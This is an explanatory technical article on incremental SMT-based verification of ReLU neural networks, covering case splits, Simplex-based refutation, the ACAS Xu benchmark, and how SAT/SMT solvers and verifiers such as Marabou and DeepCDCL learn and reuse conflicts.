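# Incremental satisfiability modulo theories for verifying deep neural networks

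## What does an SMT-based verifier check, and how does it reach an answer?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole region of inputs, whereas testing can only sample points. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a rule about the outputs. It returns either a proof that the network obeys the rule everywhere in the region or an input that breaks it. One family of verifiers grew out of solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), programs that decide whether a set of logical and numerical constraints has a solution.

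Such proofs can take hours or days even for networks of a few hundred neurons, and users usually need more than one. They shrink the region or adjust the network's weights, then run the verifier again. Incremental verification is the attempt to reuse work from the earlier run. How much a solver can reuse depends on what it builds up while solving.

### From a network to constraints

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. Here that function is the ReLU, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

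A safety property consists of a network f, an input region X and a set P of acceptable outputs, and it holds if f(x) lies in P for every x in X. Verifiers check the property by searching for a violation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification query as an input region and a forbidden output set. The query is SAT if some input in the region makes the network produce a forbidden output, which means the property fails. It is UNSAT if no such input exists, which means the property holds. A complete verifier always reaches the correct answer if it has enough time.

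The most common property is local robustness. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. It is locally robust around an input x0 if it picks the same label for every input near x0, where "near" normally means that each coordinate differs from that of x0 by at most some radius r. For this property, the forbidden set contains every output in which another label has the highest score.

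A small network from Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, is enough to show all the machinery. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

x3 = 0.2x1 − 0.7x2 − 0.1,  x4 = 0.8x1 − 0.8x2,  y = 0.4 ReLU(x3) + 0.6 ReLU(x4)

The rule is y < 0.3, so the solver checks whether y ≥ 0.3 is possible. With x5 = ReLU(x3) and x6 = ReLU(x4), it looks for values that satisfy the input bounds, the negated rule y ≥ 0.3, three linear equations and the two ReLU relations. Without the ReLU relations, this would be an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve.

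### Case splits and bounds

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. In its active phase, x3 ≥ 0 and x5 = x3; in its inactive phase, x3 ≤ 0 and x5 = 0. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the remaining problem is a linear program. Checking every combination of phases is impractical because n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

General-purpose solvers do have this problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave several of them eight simple, satisfiable queries about two aircraft-control networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases, but otherwise timed out. Reluplex, the specialised solver introduced in the same paper, solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

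Specialised solvers fix phases one at a time, and only when necessary. A case split divides the query in two by making one ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other. The splits form a search tree whose root is the original query. Each step down the tree fixes one more phase, and each leaf is a subproblem that the solver either settled or never visited. At every node, the solver first computes bounds on the neurons. If the bounds exclude the forbidden outputs, the node is UNSAT and the solver does not split it further. If the bounds are inconclusive, the solver splits again. This method of alternating between bounding and splitting is called branch and bound, and most current verifiers use it, whether or not they come from the SMT tradition.

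The crudest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which pushes the range of each neuron forward through the layers. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes it as the opening step of Planet, an SMT-based verifier that Rüdiger Ehlers built in the same year as Reluplex. In the example, x3 lies between −1 and 0.8 and x4 between −1.6 and 1.6, so y is at most 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.28. That decides nothing. It does not fix a phase either, since both ranges straddle zero. (Had x3 turned out to lie between 0.1 and 0.8, its ReLU would be active throughout and would never need a split.)

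Now suppose the solver makes x4 inactive. Then x6 = 0, and y = 0.4x5 is at most 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is still slightly above 0.3. The bound is loose because x3 reaches 0.8 only at the corner x1 = 1, x2 = −1, and x4 ≤ 0 means x1 ≤ x2, which excludes that corner. Interval arithmetic computes the range of x3 from the input box and ignores the split. DeepPoly, a widely used method that propagates linear formulas instead of plain ranges, has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues point out that it only works forwards, so fixing the phase of one neuron cannot tighten the bounds of another in the same layer.

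A linear program can use the split. The remaining obstacle is x5 = ReLU(x3), whose phase is undecided, and the standard remedy is the triangle relaxation, for which Yang and colleagues cite Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). If the input x of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the relaxation replaces the output z = ReLU(x) with three inequalities:

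z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the true ReLU runs along its two lower edges. In the example, l = −1 and u = 0.8, so x5 ≤ 0.8(x3 + 1)/1.8. When x1 ≤ x2, the largest possible x3 is 0.4, at the corner (−1, −1), which gives x5 ≤ 0.622 and y ≤ 0.249. Because this bound is below 0.3, the whole half with x4 inactive is UNSAT and x3 needs no split. The true maximum of y in that half is 0.16.

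The relaxation adds points to the set of candidate solutions and never removes any. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the original problem has none either. But a solution to the relaxed problem may violate a ReLU constraint, in which case it doesn't show that the original problem has a solution.

### The Simplex tableau and the row that ends a search

In a standard SMT solver, a SAT solver makes the true-or-false choices, and a theory solver checks whether any numbers are consistent with those choices. The usual theory solver for linear constraints is the Simplex method, which Reluplex extends to handle ReLU relations directly.

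Simplex keeps its equations in a table called the tableau. Each row expresses one variable, called basic, as a linear combination of non-basic variables. Every variable also has a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value. The solver may change the value of a non-basic variable freely, and the rows then determine the values of the basic ones. If a basic variable is outside its bounds, the solver first has to pivot. It solves that variable's row for one of the non-basic variables and substitutes the result into all the other rows, so the basic variable becomes non-basic and the other becomes basic. A pivot rewrites the equations without changing their solutions. Constants such as the −0.1 in the example are represented by extra variables whose lower and upper bounds are equal.

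A single row can be enough to prove UNSAT. Take a row b = a₁z₁ + … + aₖzₖ, and let l and u stand for lower and upper bounds. The right-hand side is largest when every z with a positive coefficient sits at its upper bound and every z with a negative coefficient at its lower bound. If even that value is too small for b, no solution exists:

l(b) > Σ max(aⱼ, 0) u(zⱼ) + Σ min(aⱼ, 0) l(zⱼ)

The mirror image also works: if the smallest possible value of the right-hand side exceeds u(b), the answer is again UNSAT.

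When x4 is inactive and x3 is active in the example, x6 = 0 and x5 = x3. With x1 and x2 non-basic, the output row is y = 0.08x1 − 0.28x2 − 0.04. Its right-hand side can reach 0.08 + 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.32, and y only has to be at least 0.3, so the row doesn't rule this case out. Pivoting x4 with x1 turns the equation for x4 into x1 = 1.25x4 + x2 and the output row into y = 0.1x4 − 0.2x2 − 0.04. Because x4 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ −1, the right-hand side is now at most 0.16, which is below y's lower bound of 0.3, so the row proves this case UNSAT.

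The two rows represent the same problem and differ only in which variables are basic. This choice of variables takes little space to store, and DeepInc, the solver Yang and colleagues built for networks with changed weights, relies on it.

Even when the same sum does not refute anything, it may be lower than the current upper bound of b, in which case it becomes the new upper bound. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, this tightening often fixed the phases of all the others.

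Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It first repairs variables that are out of bounds, then pairs that violate the relation, and it splits on a pair only after five repairs of that pair have failed. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau if the error was too large, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

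Most of the incremental work builds on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the solver has changed since Reluplex. By default, it now runs a DeepPoly-style bound analysis at every new node of the search tree. Instead of repairing ReLU pairs one at a time, it uses DeepSoI, which adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLUs and tries to reduce that sum to zero. Marabou also avoids adding equations when it splits. In the example, it would introduce a variable a = x5 − x3 with a ≥ 0 before any split. The active phase then adds the bound a ≤ 0, and the inactive phase adds x5 ≤ 0, so a split only changes a bound. In the developers' measurements, this cut the Simplex engine's running time by more than half.

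Marabou can also produce a proof. For each UNSAT leaf, it records how to combine the original equations into one that cannot hold within the variables' bounds. This is the row argument in a form that a separate checker can verify. It partly addresses the concern about floating-point errors, but as of 2024 proof production did not yet work with some of Marabou's features, including parallel solving.

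### The example from start to finish

Yang and colleagues trace Reluplex on the example query. The solver starts with both inputs at −1, which gives x3 = 0.4 and x4 = 0, and sets x5, x6 and y to zero. Since x5 cannot be smaller than x3, the solver pivots and raises x5 to 0.4, which raises y to 0.16. The query requires y ≥ 0.3, so the solver pivots again and raises x6 to 0.233. Now y is 0.3 and every bound holds, but x6 should equal ReLU(x4), which is still zero. Undoing the last pivot puts y back below 0.3. Because the solver is repeating the same steps, it splits on x4.

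The solver checks the inactive half first. Once again, the bound is 0.32 and the local search finds nothing, so it splits on x3. If x3 is also inactive, y is zero, and if x3 is active, y is at most 0.16, so both leaves are UNSAT. Applying the triangle relaxation at this point would have proved the whole half UNSAT without the split.

In the half where x4 is active, the solver splits on x3 once more and tries the inactive phase. There it finds x1 = 0.675 and x2 = 0.05. These inputs give x3 = 0, x4 = 0.5 and y = 0.3, which breaks the rule. The solver therefore returns SAT and stops.

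The tree that remains has the query at its root and two branches below it, one for each phase of x4. Each of them branches again on x3, which makes four leaves:

| x4 | x3 | Largest y possible in the leaf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | UNSAT |
| inactive | active | 0.16 | UNSAT |
| active | inactive | 0.411 | SAT, at (0.675, 0.05) |
| active | active | 1.28 | not visited |

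A single evaluation of the network at the corner (1, −1), in the unvisited leaf, would have settled the query, because y = 1.28 there. But the solver's longer search also refuted two combinations of phases. It found a counterexample for a third and gave no information about the last.

### How hard the problem is

ReLU verification is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for Boolean satisfiability and many other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating Boolean formulas into networks. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can encode the clause "a or b or c".

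Their proof had gaps. For instance, the extra neurons meant to keep every input close to 0 or 1 also allowed 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their argument also shows that the hard part is finding the right phase for each ReLU. Once the phases are known, a linear program can confirm a SAT answer in polynomial time, so verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. A search tree records the attempts to find the right phases.

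*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that plain enumeration is essentially the best possible method for several basic questions about ReLU networks, including whether the output can ever be positive. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about Boolean satisfiability. Enumeration's running time has an exponent that grows with the number of inputs and layers.

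*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, even after small random changes to every weight and bias, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. Hard instances therefore do not always depend on coincidences among the weights that a little noise would destroy.

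These results all concern the worst case, and Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The results also leave open whether a solver can answer a query quickly after solving a similar one, which has to be tested on a benchmark.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The usual benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored neural networks as a replacement. They ended up with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

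Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible values of the previous advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and its five outputs score "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The option with the lowest score becomes the new advice.

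Katz and colleagues stated ten properties for these networks. Property 3, for example, concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours in total and with 52,080 splits. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex took about four and a half days and 1.5 million splits to prove it for 41 networks, and timed out on the other four. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged only 47, although each network has 300 ReLUs.

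This spread of difficulty helps explain why the benchmark has lasted. The networks are small enough for exact methods and come from a real application, and the properties are meaningful to engineers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the scored benchmarks, with 186 combinations of network and property and a limit of 116 seconds for each. The leading tools in that competition combine branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors. Marabou, which came second in 2023, was not among the 13 entrants.

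### Where related queries come from

A verifier receives nearly identical queries in two situations. In one, the network stays the same and the property being checked changes. For example, measuring a classifier's robustness around a given input requires trying several radii, because the largest radius at which it is robust isn't known in advance. Katz and colleagues tried five radii on an ACAS Xu network. For one input, Reluplex found counterexamples at 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025 and 0.01, so the limit lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Reluplex ran every query from scratch.

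Elsaleh and colleagues list other tasks of this kind. One is finding a small set of input features that by themselves guarantee the network's decision, which takes a long series of queries about the same input. Another is splitting a difficult input region into smaller boxes and verifying each one. These tasks can produce narrower queries, whose input region and forbidden output set both lie inside those of an earlier query.

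In the other situation, the question stays the same and the network changes. Yang and colleagues mainly have network repair in mind: an engineer finds a counterexample, adjusts the weights to remove it, and then has to check that the rule now holds and that the adjustment has not broken other rules. Adversarial training, which retrains a network on inputs that fooled it, also changes the network being checked. So do verifiers that begin with a simplified version of the network and add detail whenever the simplification produces a false alarm.

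A repair may change every weight slightly, which gives every row of the tableau new coefficients. The neurons still correspond one to one, so the old search tree still makes sense for the new network. In the example, the row that refuted the leaf with x4 inactive and x3 active limited y to at most 0.16, when the query needed 0.3. That refutation would probably still hold after a slight change in the weights, but the solver has to recompute the row to confirm this.

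## How do SAT and SMT solvers carry work from one query to the next?

Engineers who check circuits were solving series of nearly identical queries long before anyone verified neural networks. They might ask whether a circuit can fail within ten steps and then within eleven, and most of the second formula copies the first. SAT solvers have been able to exploit this overlap since the 1990s. Their methods all depend on one rule about which conclusions stay true when the constraints change.

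### Which learned clauses survive a change?

A SAT solver works on clauses, each of which requires at least one of its literals to be true (a literal is a Boolean variable or its negation). The solver guesses the value of a variable and works out what follows. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, it sets the remaining one to true, which is called unit propagation. If all of a clause's literals become false, a solver with clause learning traces the failure back to the guesses that caused it and records a new clause that forbids that combination. *Effective SAT Solving* (Sörensson, 2008) compares learned clauses to a cache because they spare the solver from deriving the same failure again elsewhere in the search.

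Take three clauses:

1. ¬a ∨ b
2. ¬a ∨ ¬b
3. a ∨ c

If the solver guesses that a is true, clause 1 forces b to be true and clause 2 then fails. The solver learns ¬a, which follows from clauses 1 and 2. Because a must be false, clause 3 forces c to be true, so c follows from all three clauses.

Adding a fourth clause can only remove solutions. Whatever held in every solution before still holds in those that remain, so the solver can safely keep both ¬a and c. Removing a clause can invalidate them. Without clause 3, ¬a still holds, because the solver never used clause 3 to derive it, but c no longer has to be true. Without clause 2, ¬a no longer has to hold either, since a and b can now both be true.

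Keeping ¬a at that point could make the solver answer incorrectly. Suppose the user removes clause 2 and adds ¬c. The clauses then have a solution, with a and b true and c false. But a solver that still had ¬a would combine it with clause 3 to conclude that c must be true, which contradicts ¬c, and answer UNSAT. In verification, the solver would then report a false property as proved.

A learned clause remains valid when constraints are added. It also remains valid when a constraint is removed, as long as its derivation did not use that constraint. If the derivation did use it, the clause may still follow from the remaining constraints, but the solver no longer has a proof that it does.

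### Adding clauses

The simplest incremental solver only allows clauses to be added, so the premises of its earlier deductions are never removed. John Hooker introduced this approach in 1993. *An Incremental Branch-and-Bound Method for the Satisfiability Problem* (1998) likewise defines the incremental satisfiability problem as deciding whether a satisfiable set of clauses stays satisfiable when more are added. It compares its method with Hooker's incremental version of the Davis–Putnam–Loveland procedure, the search by guessing and unit propagation that modern SAT solvers extend.

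A series of queries that only adds clauses ends at the first UNSAT answer, because adding more clauses cannot make the formula satisfiable again. Many applications also need to remove clauses. Satire, a solver from 2001, let users remove any clause, but it then had to delete every learned clause that depended on the removed one, which required extra record-keeping during the search.

Even adding clauses can lead to a wrong answer if the solver has deleted earlier ones. Suppose a formula contains a ∨ b, and ¬b appears nowhere in it. A solver may delete the clause, since it can always satisfy it by making b true. If the user later adds ¬a and ¬b, the correct answer is UNSAT, but without the deleted clause the solver can wrongly answer SAT. The survival rule doesn't prevent this, because it covers only what the solver has derived from its clauses. Fazekas (2025) notes that simplification in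 incremental solvers still needs additional care for reasons like this.

### Assumptions and activation literals

Een and Sörensson (2003), in *Temporal Induction by Incremental SAT Solving*, found a way to withdraw constraints without tracking dependencies, using five lines of additional code. Their solver accepts a list of assumptions with each query. These are literals that must be true for that query only, and the solver treats them as its first guesses. If a failure depends on a guess, the clause learned from it includes the negation of that guess. Every learned clause therefore remains valid when the assumptions change, and the solver can keep them all.

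Assumptions are single literals, but they can switch whole clauses on and off. To make clause 2 removable, the user introduces a new variable s, called an activation literal, and writes the clause as ¬s ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b. While s is an assumption, the new clause has the same effect as the original. Without that assumption, the solver can satisfy the clause by making s false.

When the solver now guesses a, it reaches the same dead end as before, but it learns the clause ¬s ∨ ¬a. The extra literal shows that the conclusion depends on clause 2. To remove clause 2 permanently, the user adds ¬s as a clause. This satisfies clause 2 and every clause derived from it, so ordinary simplification deletes them. Clauses derived only from clauses 1 and 3 don't contain ¬s, so they stay in use.

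Paradox, a program that Sörensson wrote with Koen Claessen, uses this method to search for finite structures that satisfy a set of logical axioms. It tries structures with one element, then two, then three. At size 2 it needs a clause requiring a constant to equal element 1 or element 2, which is too strict at size 3. Paradox attaches an activation literal to each such clause and disables the clause when the size grows. In preliminary tests, solving the sizes incrementally often cut the total time in the SAT solver by at least half.

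Een and Sörensson's own application was proving that a circuit never reaches a bad state. Temporal induction does this with two series of queries. In the base series, the solver looks for a path of n steps from an initial state to a bad one. In the induction series, it looks for a run of n + 1 good states, starting anywhere, that leads to a bad one. If the second search fails for some n and the first has failed for every length up to it, the property always holds. (The full method also requires the states in a run to differ from one another.)

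To move from n to n + 1 in the base series, the solver adds clauses for one more step of the circuit. It treats the property's failure at step n as a temporary assumption, which it drops after an UNSAT answer. It then permanently adds the constraint that the property holds at step n. The description of the initial states never changes, so clauses derived from it remain useful in every later round.

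Sörensson reports that, for 24 circuit properties that hold, the incremental solver finished every induction series within the ten-minute limit. Starting a fresh solver for each query ran out of time on 11 of them. On the other 13, the incremental solver was 1.1 to 7.4 times as fast, with larger gains where the proof needed a long induction. Some of this speedup came from not having to read in the formula again, which the experiment did not measure separately.

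When both series ran in a single solver, so that each could use the other's learned clauses, most of the 24 properties took longer than with two separate solvers. One took 492 seconds instead of 40. Learned clauses also slow propagation as they accumulate, so SAT solvers regularly delete those that look least useful. Sörensson and Claessen pointed out that a clause that looks useless in one query might help in the next, and left open which clauses an incremental solver should keep.

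### Push and pop

SMT solvers usually provide a stack of constraints. The push command marks the current set of constraints, and pop removes everything added since the last mark. A user can load a large set of shared constraints once, push, add the constraints specific to one query, solve it, pop, and go on to the next.

A solver can implement push and pop with activation literals. Each push creates a new activation literal, which the solver attaches to every constraint added at that level. For each query, the solver assumes the literals of all open levels, and pop permanently sets the newest one to false. Clauses learned from the common part survive the pop, while clauses that depend on the removed level disappear with it. A simpler solver could delete everything it learned since the push, which would be just as sound but would also discard conclusions that depend only on the common part.

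The stack suits queries that share a fixed core and differ in a few constraints on top. It helps less when a constraint near the bottom changes, because the user has to pop almost everything to reach it.

### Restarting Simplex

The theory solver needs a similar ability, since the SAT solver adds and withdraws numerical constraints within a single search. Early Simplex-based solvers added a row to the tableau for each new constraint and deleted it on backtracking, and the deletion could require a pivot. Dutertre and de Moura avoided this in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (2006) by giving every linear expression its own variable in advance. A constraint such as x + y ≤ 2 becomes the equation s = x + y and the bound s ≤ 2. The equations stay fixed during the search, and only the bounds change. Marabou applies the same idea with its extra variable a = x5 − x3.

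Before tightening a bound, the solver saves the old bound on a stack and restores it when backtracking. The tableau can stay as it is. The solver also keeps the last set of variable values that passed a full check. Because those values satisfied the tighter bounds, they also satisfy the earlier, looser ones, so backtracking needs no pivots.

Their example has two equations, s1 = y − x and s2 = x + y, and the bounds −8 ≤ x ≤ −4 and s1 ≤ 1. One pivot rewrites the equations as y = x + s1 and s2 = 2x + s1, and the solver finds the values x = −4, y = −3, s1 = 1 and s2 = −7. If the SAT solver now adds s2 ≥ −3, the bounds can't all hold, because s2 = 2x + s1 is at most −8 + 1 = −7. The theory solver reports the three conflicting bounds, x ≤ −4, s1 ≤ 1 and s2 ≥ −3, which the SAT solver can turn into a conflict clause.

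The bound x ≥ −8 is not part of this explanation, so the conflict remains when that bound is removed. Loosening x ≤ −4 to x ≤ −2 removes the conflict, because s2 can then reach −3. Dutertre and de Moura's explanations are minimal, meaning no proper subset of the bounds is contradictory. They had seen dramatic speedups from minimal explanations in their earlier solvers. A short explanation is also easier to reuse, because fewer changes can invalidate it.

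Their prototype left 62 of 1,343 benchmark problems unsolved with a limit of one hour each, compared with 229 for Yices, the next best solver that could handle the whole set. They attributed this to backtracking quickly, simplifying the equations before the search, and propagating bounds with little computation. By 2013, according to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, nearly every leading SMT solver, including Z3 and CVC4, used the method as the core of its linear arithmetic.

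A solver can start from an old basis between queries as well as within one. The basis (the choice of which variables are basic) only determines how the solver writes the equations, so the last query's basis is valid for any new bounds. If the bounds have moved only slightly, the old values are probably almost right, and a few pivots may be enough to repair them. A warm start from a poor basis may require extra pivots, but it can't produce a wrong answer.

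### Why changed weights break the scheme

Dutertre and de Moura's explanations contain only bounds because the equations never change during the search, but the equations are still premises. In the example, the conflict depends on s2 = x + y just as much as on x ≤ −4, and a different coefficient would give a different maximum.

A new circuit step adds clauses without changing the old ones, and a small program edit replaces a few constraints among many. For a neural network, the equations contain the weights, and every weight can change when the network is retrained or quantized (rounded to a coarser number format). An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights in 305 equations, and after retraining probably none of those equations is exactly the same. Almost every conflict the verifier found in the old network then depends on at least one equation that has changed.

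Activation literals would not help. A verifier could attach one to each equation, so that every learned conflict includes the literals of the equations used to derive it. Loading the new weights would then disable all the old equations, and therefore nearly all the old conflicts.

Yang and colleagues say DeepInc needed a different approach because changing a network's weights is a quantitative change, while classical incremental solving is designed for qualitative ones. A change of weights may alter every constraint, although the total alteration is small. They conclude that neither reusing clauses nor solving under assumptions suits this setting.

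The survival rule makes no exception for small changes. In the two-input example, y can reach at most 0.16 when x4 is inactive and x3 is active, and the query needs 0.3. If the query were y ≥ 0.165, this pair of phases would still be impossible, but changing the weight −0.7 to −0.72 would raise the maximum to 0.168 and make the conflict false. An old conflict is therefore only a good guess about where the new network can be refuted, and DeepInc checks such guesses one by one.

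Simplex also loses part of its warm start. The choice of basic variables still makes sense, but the old values generally don't satisfy the new equations.

None of this happens when the network stays the same and the input region shrinks. Only bounds change, and tightening a bound amounts to adding a constraint. Suppose both inputs of the small network must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of −1 and 1. The row that refuted the pair of phases, y = 0.1x4 − 0.2x2 − 0.04, still holds, and its maximum falls from 0.16 to 0.06. Shrinking the region may change a ReLU's triangle relaxation, but the old triangle contains the new one, so any refutation that used the old one remains valid. Elsaleh and colleagues rely on this case to reuse conflicts in Marabou.

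Enlarging the region removes constraints, so the old conflict can become invalid even though the weights are unchanged. If the inputs may range from −2 to 2, the point (−2, −2) gives x3 = 0.9 and x4 = 0. The output is then 0.36, so the point is a counterexample with the same pair of phases that the solver had ruled out on the smaller region.

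## How does a verifier learn a conflict worth keeping?

Every dead end in a verifier's search produces a conflict, because the phases the solver fixed on the way there cannot all occur together. Recording all of these phases takes almost no computation. But often only a few of them caused the contradiction, and a conflict containing only those applies to much more of the search. Finding them takes more computation, and verifiers differ mainly in how they do it.

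### Why short conflicts prune more

In the two-input example, the solver refuted two leaves, both with x4 inactive. Listing every split on each path gives two clauses:

1. x4 active ∨ x3 active
2. x4 active ∨ x3 inactive

Since x3 must be either active or inactive, x4 has to be active. The general rule is called resolution. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the solver can drop that variable and merge the rest of the two clauses. Here, resolution turns the two conflicts into the single conflict {x4 inactive}.

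So far this saves nothing, because the search had already finished with that half of the tree. It helps when the path contains irrelevant splits. Suppose the example were part of a larger network, and the solver had split on another neuron, x7, before x4. The path conflicts would then include the phase of x7, and the solver would have to refute the same two leaves again under x7's other phase. If x7 played no part in the refutation, the clause "x4 active" holds in both phases and makes the second refutation unnecessary.

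A conflict with c phases in a network of n ReLUs excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ combinations, so dropping a phase from a conflict doubles the number it excludes. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, use this formula to argue that learning helps most on large networks. In the largest network they tested, with 62,464 neurons, their solver NeuralSAT learned clauses of 16 phases on average. A clause of that length excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations, but that is only one in 65,536 of the total. A path conflict with 47 phases, the average maximum depth that Reluplex reached on one ACAS Xu property, would exclude about one in 140 trillion.

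### Testing which splits matter

Planet, the SMT-based verifier from 2017, shortened its conflicts with a technique from linear programming called elastic filtering. The filter gives the constraint behind each split some slack and computes the smallest total slack that makes the problem solvable. It then enforces the split that needed the most slack and solves again, repeating until no solution remains. The enforced splits form the conflict.

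At the leaf where x4 is inactive and x3 is active, the two splits impose x6 ≤ 0 and x5 − x3 ≤ 0, which the filter loosens to x6 ≤ s and x5 − x3 ≤ t. The smallest s + t that allows y ≥ 0.3 has s = 0.2 and t = 0, so the filter enforces x6 ≤ 0 first. The triangle relaxation then keeps y below 0.25 however large t is, so the linear program has no solution. The filter has found the conflict {x4 inactive} from one leaf instead of two.

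Each round requires solving another linear program. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DEEPCDCL*, adopted Planet's method and found that it was often slow. Their verifier, DeepCDCL, therefore runs it in the background. In their experiments, ten threads searched, using Z3 for the true-or-false choices and Marabou for the numerical part, while ten others analysed refuted paths. When a search thread refutes a path, it records the full path as a provisional conflict and moves on. The analysis threads always take the newest refuted path and put any short conflict they find into a pool that all the search threads read.

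DeepCDCL also checks at the start whether the linear program has a solution with every split enforced. If so, the program can't be used to explain the dead end, and further filtering is pointless. Otherwise, DeepCDCL replaces some of the one-by-one rounds with a binary search over the splits.

Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks and on MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers. On ACAS Xu, DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries and two more SAT queries than Marabou, and it was more than 100 times as fast on 11 queries. On MNIST, it solved four more UNSAT queries but six fewer SAT queries. In one MNIST query that they traced, Marabou explored 179 nodes and refuted 90 paths, while DeepCDCL explored 17 nodes and refuted five paths.

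In the single traced query, learned clauses cut down the search tree. The overall speedups are harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues also limited how often the solver partitions the input region and removed data structures that slowed Marabou's backtracking.

### Tracing phases back to guesses

NeuralSAT follows the usual SMT design. It records the clause responsible for each phase that follows from others. When the search fails, it traces these records backwards to shorten the conflict without solving anything again.

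Duong and colleagues illustrate this with four clauses, in which v1 means that neuron 1 is active:

1. ¬v1 ∨ v2
2. ¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5
3. ¬v2 ∨ v4
4. ¬v3 ∨ ¬v4

Suppose the solver's third guess made v5 false and its sixth guess makes v1 true. Clause 1 then forces v2, clause 3 forces v4 and clause 2 forces v3, which violates clause 4. v3 and v4 trace back to only v1 and ¬v5, so the solver learns ¬v1 ∨ v5. The fourth and fifth guesses did not contribute to the conflict, so the solver can return directly to the third guess, where the new clause immediately makes v1 false.

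NeuralSAT handles phases fixed by bounds in a similar way. In another example, making one neuron active raises the lower bound of a second neuron above zero, so the second must be active too. If that pair leads to a contradiction, the conflict needs to include only the first neuron.

When a numerical bound ends a branch, the solver needs more than clause tracing. If 30 phases are fixed and the output bound excludes every forbidden output, the solver must still find which of the 30 the bound depended on. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) write in *PICID* that earlier verifiers either listed the phases naively or called a solver again to shorten the list. The PICID verifier identifies the phases from the proof that the branch is a dead end.

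### Reading the conflict off a proof

Marabou's proof for an UNSAT leaf is a list of weights, one for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding the results gives an expression that must equal zero. If the variables' bounds keep that expression below zero, the leaf has no solution. A variant of Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever linear equations and bounds contradict each other.

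In the leaf with x4 inactive and x3 active, a weight of 1 on the output equation and 0 on all the others is enough:

0.4x5 + 0.6x6 − y = 0

Suppose the solver has derived x5 ≤ 0.4. Since x6 ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0.3, the left-hand side is at most 0.16 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.14, so it cannot equal zero.

The bound x5 ≤ 0.4 needs its own proof. Combining the equations for x3 and x4 gives x3 = 0.25x4 − 0.5x2 − 0.1, which is at most 0.4 when x4 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ −1. A ReLU's output cannot exceed 0.4 if its input doesn't, so x5 ≤ 0.4. This is a bound-tightening lemma, with its own list of weights for the linear part and a separate rule for the ReLU step.

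PICID works backwards from the leaf and looks up where each bound in the sum came from:

| Bound used | Where it came from | Effect on the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0.3 | the query | none |
| x6 ≤ 0 | the split that made x4 inactive | add "x4 inactive" |
| x5 ≤ 0.4 | a lemma | examine the lemma's proof |
| x4 ≤ 0, in the lemma | the split that made x4 inactive | already added |
| x2 ≥ −1, in the lemma | the query | none |

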